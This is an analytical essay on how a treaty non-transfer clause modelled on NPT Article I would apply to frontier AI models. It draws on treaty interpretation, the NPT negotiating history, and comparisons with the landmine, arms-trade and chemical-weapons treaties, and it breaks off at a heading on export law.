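# What counts as "transfer" of a frontier AI model under a treaty non-transfer clause

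## What a non-transfer clause says, and what can pass when a model is shared

A non-transfer clause is a treaty provision in which a state agrees not to pass a specified thing, or control over it, to others. The best-known example is Article I of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The NPT dates from 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1970), a circular from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites under the treaty.

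In recent years, researchers and advocacy groups have proposed similar treaties for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, whose abilities could endanger public safety. Anyone who drafts such a treaty has to decide what counts as transferring a model. The answer is mostly obvious for a warhead, but a model is a file plus the machinery that runs it, and a company can sell access to it around the world without giving customers the file.

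### The parts of NPT Article I

Article I binds each "nuclear-weapon State", the only term the treaty defines. Under Article IX, a state qualifies if it manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), does not define transfer or control.

A semicolon divides the article. The half before it is the non-transfer clause proper, and it has four working parts:

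- The act, which is to "transfer".
- The object, which is either "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" or "control over" them.
- The recipient, "any recipient whatsoever".
- The route, "directly, or indirectly", a phrase whose meaning depends on the rules of treaty interpretation and on the negotiating record.

The clause bans the transfer of control over a weapon as well as the weapon itself. A state would therefore seem to breach it by giving another government the power to fire a warhead, even if the warhead stayed where it was. The ban applies to any recipient, including allies, companies, armed groups and other nuclear-weapon states. In the 1960s many governments expected to use nuclear explosions for digging canals and similar work. *Understanding the Text of the Treaty*, a teaching commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that the technology for such devices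 would be indistinguishable from weapons technology. The drafters therefore banned the transfer of other nuclear explosive devices as well as weapons.

The non-assistance limb follows the semicolon. It is a separate promise "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire the weapon. It covers far more kinds of conduct than the transfer ban, since advice or a drawing could be enough to breach it. But it covers fewer recipients, because it applies only to non-nuclear-weapon states. One nuclear-weapon state may help another design a warhead without breaching this limb, although the transfer ban forbids handing one over.

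Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states undertake in turn not to receive such a transfer, make the weapon or seek help in making it. The treaty is less strict about ingredients. Article III lets a state supply fissionable material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes as long as the material comes under international inspection. It uses the verb "provide" rather than "transfer". Article IV goes further and commits the parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful use.

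This grading works because inspectors can usually tell a warhead from a reactor. A frontier model can't be divided this way, since the same weights that correct a student's essay may also help someone break into a computer network. A drafter who copies Article I is therefore applying a flat ban, designed for nuclear explosives with almost no civil use, to a commercial product.

### Why AI proposals borrow the clause

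*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The reasons they give for the comparison tend to be similar: both technologies have civil and military uses, both matter to the balance of power, and the nuclear case is the closest available precedent for harm on a global scale. Aaron Scher, in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, also counted the NPT among the useful analogies for a treaty on AI. The NPT probably also appeals because most states have already accepted its wording.

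The proposals borrow different parts of Article I of the NPT. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI, published a full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI's *Summary* describes the draft's opening article as modelled on Article I, but the draft's article bans states from developing or deploying superintelligence and from permitting others to do so within their jurisdiction. The duty not to permit matters more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons in 1968, when governments owned the warheads. Private companies hold most frontier models, so a state's promise not to transfer them means little unless it also covers what those companies do.

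Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, borrowed from Article III instead. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", member states would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that an international agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), took some of its principles from the NPT, and its general obligations listed "transfer" among the acts to prohibit, along with development, deployment and possession.

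MIRI and Belfield both focus mainly on hardware. MIRI argues that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, while AI chips come through a handful of firms. Belfield reports that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, and many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three. Chip controls limit who can train a frontier model and, to some extent, who can run one at scale, but they do not stop anyone from copying an existing model. Hatz reports this objection from Sastry and colleagues, who wrote that releasing trained weights carries a proliferation risk with no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware controls.

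Critics of the analogy often point to differences of this kind. Hatz replies that the nuclear precedent can still supply concepts and warnings, and make ambitious proposals respectable, even where the two technologies differ a great deal. That seems right for those uses, but it is less help to someone who wants to reuse the legal wording, because a court or treaty body will have to apply the word "transfer" to particular facts, and the differences between the technologies will decide the case.

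No AI treaty with a non-transfer clause is in force. The nearest thing to a binding AI treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Even in force, it would not settle what counts as transferring a model between states, because it deals with a different subject. The Council of Europe describes its aim as keeping AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

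The United States and China have not filled the gap. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That agreement concerns the use of AI, not its spread, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included it.

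### What a model consists of, and how people share one

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers through many small adjustments, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts their count at hundreds of billions to trillions. At two bytes per number, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Someone who has the file can use the model without anyone's permission if they also have its architecture (the plan of which numbers combine with which, and in what order), the code that carries out the plan, and enough chips.

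Inference means running a trained model, which does not change its weights. In a language model, software splits the user's text into short pieces called tokens and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Most customers never hold the file. They have API access, meaning that their programs send requests to the provider's servers through an application programming interface (API) and receive outputs such as text or code. The provider performs the inference, can see each request unless it has arranged otherwise, and can refuse a request or close the account.

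Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, so that it behaves differently or does better at some task. With fine-tuning access, the customer uploads the examples, the provider runs the extra training on its own machines, and the customer sends requests to the altered model. With prompting, by contrast, the customer only writes instructions into the request. *Article II*, a set of draft treaty definitions on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about superintelligence, makes the same distinction. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models includes training after the main run but excludes prompting, because prompting doesn't change the model's parameters (its weights).

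Providers often store the result of fine-tuning as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the base model's behaviour. Suppose one layer of the base model is a matrix $W$ with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, or 100 million numbers. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, the provider leaves $W$ alone and trains two thin matrices, $B$ with 10,000 rows and 16 columns and $A$ with 16 rows and 10,000 columns. The tuned layer then uses

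$$W' = W + BA$$

The two thin matrices together hold 320,000 numbers, about 0.3% of the original layer. They are only a correction to $W$, so the adapter is useless without $W$, but someone who already has the base weights needs only this small file to complete the tuned model.

Hosted deployment means running the model on servers in another state or operated by another party. A full copy of the weights moves to those servers, and who can use it depends on details that a contract may not mention. A provider might run the foreign servers with its own staff, send an encrypted copy to a local cloud company and keep the keys, or let that company read the file. Secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a chip that keep data hidden from the machine's operator, can make theft by the host harder. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, enclaves were common on ordinary chips but less common on the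 most advanced ones.

In distillation, someone trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. A developer might send the teacher many questions through an API, save the answers, and train the student to produce similar ones. None of the teacher's weights pass. The student has its own weights, and can be smaller than the teacher or have a different architecture.

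The table sets out what the recipient gets in each arrangement and what the provider can take back.

| Arrangement | What passes to the recipient | What the provider can still withdraw | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights, sent or published | The whole file | Updates and support; it cannot reliably recall the file | The model, with the power to run, copy and alter it |
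| Hosted deployment, provider operates the servers abroad | Outputs only, though the file sits on the host state's territory | The file and all further use, unless someone seizes or copies it first | Outputs already received |
| Hosted deployment, another party operates the servers | The whole file, readable or encrypted | The licence, and the decryption keys if the provider kept them | A working model if the host could read the file; otherwise an unusable one |
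| API access | A stream of outputs | All further use | Outputs already received |
| Fine-tuning access, adapter stays with the provider | Outputs of the tuned model; no file | The tuned model and all further use | Outputs, and the customer's own training examples |
| Fine-tuning, customer receives the adapter | A small file of changes | Access to the base model, if the provider alone holds it | The adapter, which works only with the base weights |
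| Distillation | Outputs, which the recipient uses as training data | Further outputs | A separate student model |

A provider that closes a customer's account cuts off future answers, but it cannot take back those already sent or control what the customer has built with them. Either side could count warheads sent and returned, but returning a model file does not reliably undo a transfer, because the recipient may have kept a copy and the sender never gave up its own.

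Some proposals would make more of this revocable. Belfield describes chips that slow down or stop unless their co-processor has a cryptographically signed certificate, which another party must regularly renew. If only such chips could run a frontier model, whoever issued the certificates could disable a copy even after it had left the provider's possession. Belfield presents this as a later stage of his plan.

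Governments already restrict access to AI chips. The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. A tenant of such a data centre never takes possession of a chip, but the department evidently thought remote use worth restricting, and its rules cover that use expressly.

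Article I of the NPT refers to weapons and control over them, but does not expressly mention remote use. A copied file of weights is enough like an object that this wording fits fairly easily. A customer with API access holds no part of the model, but can use it every day for as long as the provider allows. A developer who distils a model receives only text, but ends up with a model that no one can switch off from outside. The question is whether a clause written for objects covers cases in which the recipient gets only access or outputs.

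## How to read "transfer" and "directly, or indirectly" in the NPT

The NPT defines neither "transfer" nor "control", so anyone who applies Article I has to work out what they mean from the general rules for interpreting treaties. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties states these rules in its Articles 31 and 32. The Convention came into force in 1980, a decade after the NPT, and the United States is not a party to it. This makes little practical difference because, as *The Legality of Nuclear-Weapons Sharing Arrangements Under International Law* (Colangelo, 2025) explains, even the United States accepts these rules as customary international law, which binds all states.

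### The steps in Articles 31 and 32

Article 31 starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in good faith. The interpreter considers their context, which includes the rest of the treaty and its preamble, and the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter also considers any later agreement among the parties about what the treaty means, and any later practice in applying it that establishes such an agreement. A word can have a "special meaning" instead of its ordinary one if there is proof that the parties intended it.

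Article 32 allows supplementary means of interpretation, chiefly the negotiating record and the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty. An interpreter may always use these to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, but may use them to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

Lawyers disagree about how strictly to keep to this order. The International Law Commission, the UN body that prepared the Convention's text, compared the process to throwing everything into a crucible at once. Colangelo agrees, and gives the negotiating record as much weight as the treaty's words. Hood (2025), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot*, turns to the record only when the text does not settle the question. She argues that a document from one or two governments counts only if every negotiating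 state had access to it and they came to share an understanding of it. This difference in method matters a great deal because the most important exchanges about Article I took place privately between the United States and the Soviet Union.

### Two ordinary meanings of "transfer"

Hood takes two senses of "transfer" from the Merriam-Webster dictionary: to convey something from one person, place or situation to another (the conveyance sense), and to make over possession or control of something (the handover sense). The two usually give the same answer. For example, a government that sells a warhead and ships it abroad has transferred it in both senses.

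The conveyance and handover senses of "transfer" lead to different conclusions when a state stations weapons abroad but keeps control of them. The United States keeps nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, and in peacetime they stay in American custody. It has transferred them in the conveyance sense, because they have moved from one country to another, but not in the handover sense, because the host country neither possesses nor controls them.

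The context does not clearly favour either sense. Article I mentions transferring weapons and transferring control over them separately, so one might argue that transferring a weapon must mean something other than giving up control of it. Hood finds this argument inconclusive. The drafters may have wanted to ban both handing over a weapon together with control of it and handing over control alone while the weapon stays where it is. In that case, the separate mention of control would not be redundant, even if "transfer" has the handover sense.

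Article II gives the handover sense some support. It pairs the promise not to receive a transfer with a promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons, which suggests that the drafters were mainly worried about new states acquiring them. A state that hosts a foreign bomb guarded by foreign soldiers has not acquired it in any normal sense. But this is weak evidence, because the promise about transfer is separate and could be broader than the promise about acquisition.

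Hood notes that a permissive reading of "transfer" fits poorly with the treaty's purpose of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments that take part in stationing reply that weapons have spread only when ownership or control has passed. Colangelo adds that an ally under American protection has less reason to build its own nuclear weapons, so stationing may keep the number of nuclear powers down. The appeal to purpose therefore depends on what counts as proliferation, which is close to the original question of what counts as transfer.

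Later practice has not settled the matter either. Practice can fix a treaty's meaning only if it is "concordant, common and consistent". Hood read the records of all ten of the treaty's review conferences, held roughly every five years from 1975 to 2022. In 1975 the parties declared that everyone had faithfully observed Articles I and II, while both superpowers openly stationed nuclear weapons abroad. This looks like acceptance of stationing, although Yugoslavia stated for the record that the document did not reflect the real divisions at the conference.

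Governments disagreed more openly afterwards. In 1985 Sri Lanka argued that placing nuclear weapons on an ally's soil was a transfer prohibited by Article I. Venezuela said in 1990 that the articles did not explicitly forbid this if the owner kept jurisdiction and control. Russia called NATO's arrangements a "blatant violation" in 2015, then sent its own warheads to Belarus in 2023 and cited the American example as justification. Hood concludes that the parties have never agreed on whether the treaty allows such placement, and the conference records support her conclusion.

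### Hayashi, Colangelo and the argument from special meaning

In a 2021 article that Hood and Colangelo discuss, Mika Hayashi concluded more firmly that the NPT permits NATO's arrangements. Hood criticizes her method, saying that she did not examine the ordinary meaning of the treaty's terms, relied on secondary accounts of the negotiations, and looked at later practice only from 1995 onwards.

Colangelo draws on Hayashi's description of how the arrangements work, and also concludes that they are lawful. But he does check the dictionary, where he finds the same ambiguity as Hood. He then relies mainly on the rule about special meanings. In April 1967 the United States gave the Soviet Union its written answers to allies' questions about the draft treaty. It wrote that the treaty did not deal with stationing, because stationing involved no transfer of weapons or of control over them. US officials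 had reported in a January 1967 telegram that the Soviets were not "enthusiastic" about some US interpretations, but agreed that whatever the treaty did not prohibit was permitted. Colangelo argues that the Soviet Union then acquiesced, meaning that it accepted the US position by not objecting when it had the chance.

This is probably not enough. The standard of proof, which Colangelo himself quotes, is that the parties' use of a special meaning must be "established conclusively". Selezneva, in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, writes that Moscow replied firmly that it would not be bound by one-sided interpretations, and that Washington assured Moscow it would not be. Nicholas Katzenbach, the US Under Secretary of State, accepted this in a 1968 letter that Hood quotes.

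Many other states negotiated the treaty, and Hood found no sign that the full negotiating committee discussed the American answers. A Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that Sweden had signed without knowing about them. The United States published its interpretation eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when dozens of states had already signed.

I think Hood is right that nobody has proved a special meaning, but the record favours the handover sense more than her overall verdict suggests. In 1957 the Western powers proposed a promise not to "transfer out of its control" any nuclear weapon. According to the US State Department's history of the treaty, the Soviet Union responded by seeking a ban on stationing as well. If stationing had plainly been a kind of transfer, there would have been little need for a separate ban. India later complained that the final wording of Article I made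 no attempt to deal with stationing, and in 1968 Mauritius called this a weakness of the treaty. Hood's main evidence on the other side is a Czechoslovak delegate's remark that the articles left no loopholes, but this was general praise and did not mention stationing. The evidence for the handover sense still falls short of the common understanding that Hood's test requires, and many governments reject that sense today.

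### What the drafts and the diplomats meant by "indirectly"

The word "indirectly" had a narrower meaning in the early drafts than its unqualified use in the final text would suggest. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980) gives the most detailed account of how it changed. Mohamed Shaker was in the Egyptian delegation at the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, the main forum for the negotiations. The table combines his record with the September 1966 wording that Selezneva reports.

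| Text | Who may not receive the weapon | Words attached to "indirectly" |
|---|---|---|
| US draft, 17 August 1965 | Any non-nuclear state, into its national control | "through a military alliance" |
| Soviet draft, 24 September 1965 | States, or groups of states, without nuclear weapons | "through third States or groups of States" |
| US amendments, 21 March 1966 | Non-nuclear-weapon states and associations of them | Through third states, associations of states, or military units and personnel |
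| US–Soviet working text, September 1966 | Any non-nuclear-weapon state | Individually, or collectively with other members of an alliance or group |
| Identical US and Soviet drafts, 24 August 1967 | "any recipient whatsoever" | None |

The words attached to "indirectly" in the earlier texts all concern intermediaries or groups. The negotiators were thinking of an American plan for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several countries, which the Soviet Union feared would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. The Americans wrote their draft to leave room for such a force, and the Soviets wrote theirs to rule it out. By March 1966 the Americans had adopted much of the Soviet wording about third states, but the two sides still disagreed about what counted as control.

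According to Selezneva, the phrase "any recipient whatsoever" settled this dispute. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the treaty to name military alliances as forbidden recipients, and the United States would not accept that. A ban on transfer to any recipient covered alliances without naming them. In the same text, the negotiators dropped the list of intermediaries but kept the word "indirectly".

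Other governments then tried to work out what "indirectly" meant on its own. In an aide-mémoire (a short diplomatic note) to the American and Soviet co-chairmen in November 1967, Switzerland took "indirect" to refer to the supply of arms, explosives or technical assistance for military purposes through a third state, whether or not that state had joined the treaty. In 1969 Gerard Smith, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told an American hearing that the phrase was there to prevent evasion, as in many US laws. His example was passing a weapon through an intermediary that was not a party to the treaty.

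Shaker also concluded that an indirect transfer was one made through an intermediary. He read "indirectly" together with "any recipient whatsoever", and counted states, individuals, companies and international organisations as possible intermediaries.

Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, thought the text was still too loose. In September 1967 it proposed adding "in any form whatsoever" after "any recipient whatsoever". Its representative explained that a transfer could be a gift or a sale, could be permanent or temporary, and could pass full ownership or only "certain attributes" of ownership. He pointed to a 1965 UN General Assembly resolution that asked for a treaty with no loopholes that would let states spread nuclear weapons "directly or indirectly" and "in any form".

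The United States and the Soviet Union, which had co-written the draft, both replied in February 1968 that Articles I and II already ruled out proliferation in any form. They said the extra words would not strengthen Article I because it had no loopholes.

### Does "indirectly" widen the route or the thing transferred?

"Indirectly" in the final text of Article I can be read in two ways. On the route reading, it affects only the path, so a state breaches the article if a weapon, or control over one, reaches the recipient through someone else. On the object reading, it also widens what counts as the thing transferred. A state could then breach the article by passing something that gives the recipient much the same benefit as the weapon or control over it, such as a set of components or detailed plans.

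The grammar favours the route reading, because "directly, or indirectly" describes how a state transfers, and the article lists separately what the state may not transfer. The drafting history and the explanations from Switzerland, Smith and Shaker also support this reading.

A paragraph in the Soviet draft of September 1965 is perhaps better evidence than any of these explanations. The draft banned direct and indirect transfer, and this paragraph separately banned nuclear states from passing on information that could help someone use nuclear weapons. The Soviets would hardly have needed it if "indirectly" already covered substitutes for the weapon. The final treaty left the paragraph out, and Shaker cites the omission as one reason allies may still consult each other about nuclear strategy.

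The United States also told its allies that the treaty covered bombs and warheads, and left states free to transfer missiles and aircraft. On this reading, a state could transfer even a missile built to carry a nuclear warhead, as long as it did not include the warhead. Shaker accepts that the treaty allowed the United States to go on selling Polaris missiles to Britain. Other states may not have shared the American view, but it is some evidence that the clause did not ban the transfer of everything close to a weapon.

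The non-assistance limb also counts against the object reading. If "transfer" already covered giving any recipient advice, designs or other help short of a finished bomb, the limb would add much less, and its restriction to non-nuclear-weapon states would make little sense.

There is still a reasonable case for the object reading. Interpreters usually prefer a reading that gives every word some effect, and on the route reading it is hard to see what "indirectly" adds to the final text. Article I already bans transfer to "any recipient whatsoever". If a nuclear state gives a bomb to an intermediary, the intermediary is itself a recipient, so the state has breached the article before the bomb goes any further.

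I think "indirectly" is largely left over from earlier drafts of the treaty. Those drafts banned transfer only to non-nuclear states or groups of them, so the word was needed to stop a state from passing weapons to them through another nuclear power. When the negotiators widened the ban to all recipients, they kept the word even though they no longer strictly needed it. Smith's comparison with US laws suggests that the Americans saw it as a standard precaution. It may also still cover a few unusual cases, such as a state that arranges a handover through an agent who never takes possession of the weapon.

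Supporters of the object reading can also point out that Smith offered the intermediary as an example, not a full definition. The Swiss note mentioned technical assistance, which is not a weapon. Some participants in the American debate worried that Moscow might one day use "indirectly" to challenge allied participation in nuclear decisions, so they evidently thought the word could cover it. They were told that the Soviets knew how the United States read the treaty and had not objected, which is a fairly weak basis for a narrow reading.

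However, most of this evidence is weak. The Swiss wrote about supply through a third state, so their note fits the route reading at least as well. They may have mentioned technical assistance because the non-assistance limb covers it. Smith spoke for only one government, after the treaty had opened for signature. Under Hood's test, neither statement counts for much unless the other negotiating states shared the same understanding.

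The exchange with the United Arab Republic deserves more weight, since both co-authors gave their answer during the negotiations. Read literally, the answer means that Article I already covers a loan, a lease or a transfer of part-ownership. This widens the kinds of interest the ban covers, but each is still an interest in a nuclear weapon. Nothing in the exchange extends the ban to information or to the benefits of a weapon that someone else keeps. The co-authors also had a motive to say as little as possible, because they had only recently agreed on wording both could accept.

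The route reading seems clearly stronger to me. The reply to the United Arab Republic supports the modest addition that a transfer can be partial or temporary, as well as roundabout. A drafter who wants a clause to cover substitutes for the thing itself should not rely on the word "indirectly" to cover them.

### What "control over" adds

The word "control" broadens the article more than "indirectly" does, because a state can transfer control of a weapon without moving it. So even if "indirectly" describes only the route a transfer takes, the article covers more than the physical handover of weapons.

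The difficulty is how much power a recipient needs before it has control. The American amendments of March 1966 included a definition. Control meant the right or ability to fire nuclear weapons without the concurrent decision of an existing nuclear-weapon state. The US representative added two details that matter for borderline cases:

- The decision to fire had to be explicit and made at the time. A general approval given in advance would not do.
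- Control depended on ability as well as legal right, so a state that could fire a weapon had control of it even if it had promised to ask first.

Under this definition, a nuclear power that kept a real veto had not transferred control. Britain's delegate agreed, and called it common sense that proliferation meant a new state or group gaining an independent ability to fire nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union thought the definition far too narrow, because a non-nuclear state could have physical access to weapons, and even own them, and still fall outside it if it could not fire them alone. Soviet delegates contrasted this with the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international ownership. In that plan, control had covered producing, owning and handling atomic materials. The delegates also asked what would happen if an ally rejected the American veto at a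 decisive moment, or found a way to open the locks on the weapons. The United States pointed to the codes and electronic devices that prevented unauthorised use.

The final treaty does not define control, and it omits the qualifiers used in earlier drafts, such as "national". An interpreter must therefore rely on the word's ordinary meaning. Hood again finds two relevant dictionary senses, which are to have "restraining or directing influence" over something and to have power over it. An ally that has a say in NATO's nuclear planning might restrain what the United States does, but it cannot direct it. Hood concludes that the text does not settle whether this kind of influence amounts to control.

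Shaker eventually adopted a more definite account from the lawyer Eric Stein, under which a nuclear-weapon state may not give up physical custody of its weapons, give anyone enough access to take them away, or give up the final decision on firing them. This combines the American concern with firing and some of the Soviet concern with access. It is a scholar's summary and not an agreed definition, but it fits both sides' positions better than the 1966 wording does.

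The host country's veto is hard to classify under any of these definitions. In the "dual key" system Hayashi describes, the United States and the host each hold a key. The host cannot fire the weapon alone, but it can stop the United States from launching it from the host's territory. Shaker argues that this is not control, because the power to refuse a launch does not include the power to decide on use, and a state is already entitled to refuse launches from its own territory. Colangelo finds the territorial argument weak, since states can sign away rights over their territory by treaty, and he thinks a veto is hard to distinguish from some degree of control.

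I think Shaker has the better argument about the purpose of the ban. The NPT exists to stop more states from being able to use nuclear weapons, and an extra veto makes their use less likely. Colangelo's stronger objection concerns who flies the aircraft. An allied pilot carrying an American bomb to its target makes the final decision on whether to drop it, whatever the formal chain of command.

The United States came close to conceding this in its 1967 answers. It maintained that stationing involved no transfer of weapons or control "unless and until a decision were made to go to war". It thus accepted that a wartime handover might be a transfer, but argued that the treaty would no longer apply by then. Hood rejects that defence. Nothing in the text suspends the treaty in war, and Article X requires a state that wants to leave because of extraordinary events to give three months' notice.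 In 1985 the parties also agreed that strict observance of Articles I and II was central to preventing proliferation "under any circumstances".

Control transfers when the recipient gets the power to act, and a contract or plan may set the date for this long before anything moves. A state can therefore keep control today but have an arrangement under which it will breach the article later.

"Indirectly" matters more for transfers of control than for transfers of physical weapons. A state might train an ally's crews, install equipment on their aircraft and hand the codes to a joint command that the ally dominates. Each step alone might not give the ally control, but together they could, and the route reading is broad enough to cover that result. The ally would still have to gain real power over the weapon, not just know how to use it or benefit from its protection.

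### Whether the words can grow to fit new technology

The meaning of a treaty's words can change after states sign it. In the leading case, the International Court of Justice (2009) decided a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over an 1858 treaty. The treaty gave Costa Rica a right of free navigation on the San Juan River "for the purposes of commerce". Nicaragua argued that "commerce" had meant trade in goods in 1858, and so did not include carrying passengers. The Court applied the word's present meaning.

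Under the Court's reasoning, an interpreter presumes, as a general rule, that the parties intended a term's meaning to evolve if the term is generic, the parties were aware that its meaning was likely to change, and the treaty is of continuing duration. Opinio Juris' *Milanovic on the ICJ’s Method of Treaty Interpretation* (2009) says that the meaning of "commerce" can therefore change each time someone applies the treaty. The post discusses an analysis by the lawyer Marko Milanovic, who thought the Court's method confused. One of the judges agreed with the Court's reading of "commerce" but for different reasons.

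"Transfer" and "control" are good candidates for this treatment because both are generic and neither depends on a particular technology. The NPT originally had a term of 25 years, but the parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. The drafters knew that nuclear technology would change, but it is harder to show that they expected the meaning of these two words to change. If a state today gave an ally the power to fire a weapon through a computer network, it would be odd to deny that this was a transfer of control just because nobody could have done it that way in 1968.

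But this doctrine cannot extend a treaty to a different kind of thing from the one it regulates. No modern meaning of "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" includes an AI model. Shaker considered a much smaller change, the invention of a nuclear explosive that could not serve as a weapon, and suggested that the parties could amend the treaty to deal with it. If even that might require an amendment, an entirely different technology such as AI needs its own treaty.

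An AI treaty that borrowed the NPT's words would be interpreted starting from its own object and date. If new ways of passing on a model emerged after the treaty was signed, evolving interpretation could help apply the words to them. The NPT's history would still matter, but less directly, because the statements made in Geneva in the 1960s would not be preparatory work for the new treaty. A court might treat them as part of the circumstances of the new treaty's conclusion if the drafters had openly modelled their clause on Article I. The old disagreements about what the words mean would then carry over to the new treaty.

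Letting the meaning of "transfer" evolve would not resolve those disagreements. The question in the river case was whether a word had come to cover more than it did in 1858, but both senses of "transfer" were in ordinary use in 1968 and still are. If a provider moves a model's weights to servers abroad but keeps sole control of them, anyone deciding whether that is a transfer faces the same choice between conveyance and handover as the NPT's parties.

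## How other treaties and export laws define transfer

Drafters of later treaties and export laws have also had to choose between conveyance and handover, and several wrote their choice into a definition. The definitions differ mainly in what must happen for an item to count as transferred. The item may have to cross a border or change owner, or someone new may have to gain control of it, learn what it contains or be able to obtain it.

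### Movement, title and control in the Mine Ban Convention

The 1997 Mine Ban Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, has a prohibition much like the NPT's and also defines transfer. Article 1 forbids its parties to transfer mines "to anyone, directly or indirectly". Under Article 2(4), transfer involves, "in addition to the physical movement" of mines into or out of national territory, "the transfer of title to and control over the mines", where title means legal ownership. The definition excludes the handover of territory that has mines in the ground. A 1996 protocol on mines and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions use almost the same definition.

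The parties have never agreed on whether a transfer of mines requires both movement across a border and a change of title and control (the cumulative reading), or whether either is enough (the alternative reading).

The difference mattered because the United States, which never joined the convention, stored mines in several countries that did. Germany, Japan, Qatar and the United Kingdom said that American stocks on their soil were not under their jurisdiction or control. The parties also disagreed about whether they could let American forces carry mines across their territory. On the cumulative reading, such transit was not a transfer, because the United States kept both title and control. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the coalition that had pressed for the convention, argued that allowing the transit of mines meant for combat probably breached the separate ban on assistance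 and possibly the ban on transfer.

The words "in addition to" and "and" support the cumulative reading, but the exception for mined territory counts against it. When a state cedes land, the mines in it do not move, so the drafters would hardly have needed the exception if every transfer required movement. They may still have added it out of caution.

Both readings also give odd results. Under the cumulative reading, a state could lend mines to an ally, or sell a stockpile already in the buyer's country, without transferring them. Under the alternative reading, a state that ships mines to its troops abroad has transferred them, although there is no recipient and Article 1 refers to transfer "to anyone". A drafter who lists several elements should therefore state whether any one of them is enough.

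The title element would be a particular problem for software because companies usually license a program and keep ownership of it. On the cumulative reading, a developer could send a model's weights to a foreign government under licence without this counting as a transfer.

### Activities and purposes in the arms treaties

Article 2 of the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty defines "transfer" as export, import, transit, trans-shipment and brokering. Transit counts whether or not ownership changes along the way. Brokering also counts, so someone who arranges a sale between two other countries takes part in a transfer even if they never hold the weapons.

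The treaty does not define the five activities. It describes them as activities of "international trade", so a state could argue that a gift or a loan is not covered. During the negotiations, China resisted covering gifts.

Under Article 2(3), the treaty does not apply when a state, or someone acting for it, moves arms across borders "for its use" and the arms remain under its ownership. A government that sends rifles to its own soldiers abroad has therefore not transferred them. This exception reflects the handover sense of "transfer", and a similar one in the NPT would have settled much of the dispute about stationing. A state that kept title but let an ally fire the weapons would not qualify, because the movement would no longer be for the state's own use. The exception would fit a company's servers abroad less neatly, because the company may own everything on them while the users are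 foreign customers.

A long list of activities is also less restrictive in the Arms Trade Treaty than it would be in a treaty like the NPT. The Arms Trade Treaty bans some transfers outright, but for most exports it only requires governments to assess the risks before approving them. The same list in a flat ban would forbid every shipment that passes through a port, including harmless ones.

The conventions on biological and chemical weapons also ban transfer outright without defining it. Article III of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention repeats the NPT's "any recipient whatsoever, directly or indirectly" almost exactly, and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans direct or indirect transfer "to anyone". In both, which transfers are banned depends mostly on how the convention defines the weapon. The biological convention covers agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have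 no peaceful justification. The chemical convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has an amount that fits that purpose. A laboratory may therefore send a vial to a vaccine maker but not to a weapons programme, although the act of sending is the same.

The Chemical Weapons Convention adds rules for the most dangerous chemicals, which a party may send only to another party and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Both states must notify the inspectors at least 30 days before the transfer, and the recipient may not pass the chemicals on to a third state. A drafter could borrow this structure for AI, but the test of purpose and quantity would be much harder to apply, because a model has no quantity that separates a medical user from a military one.

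### Sending, disclosing and making available in export law

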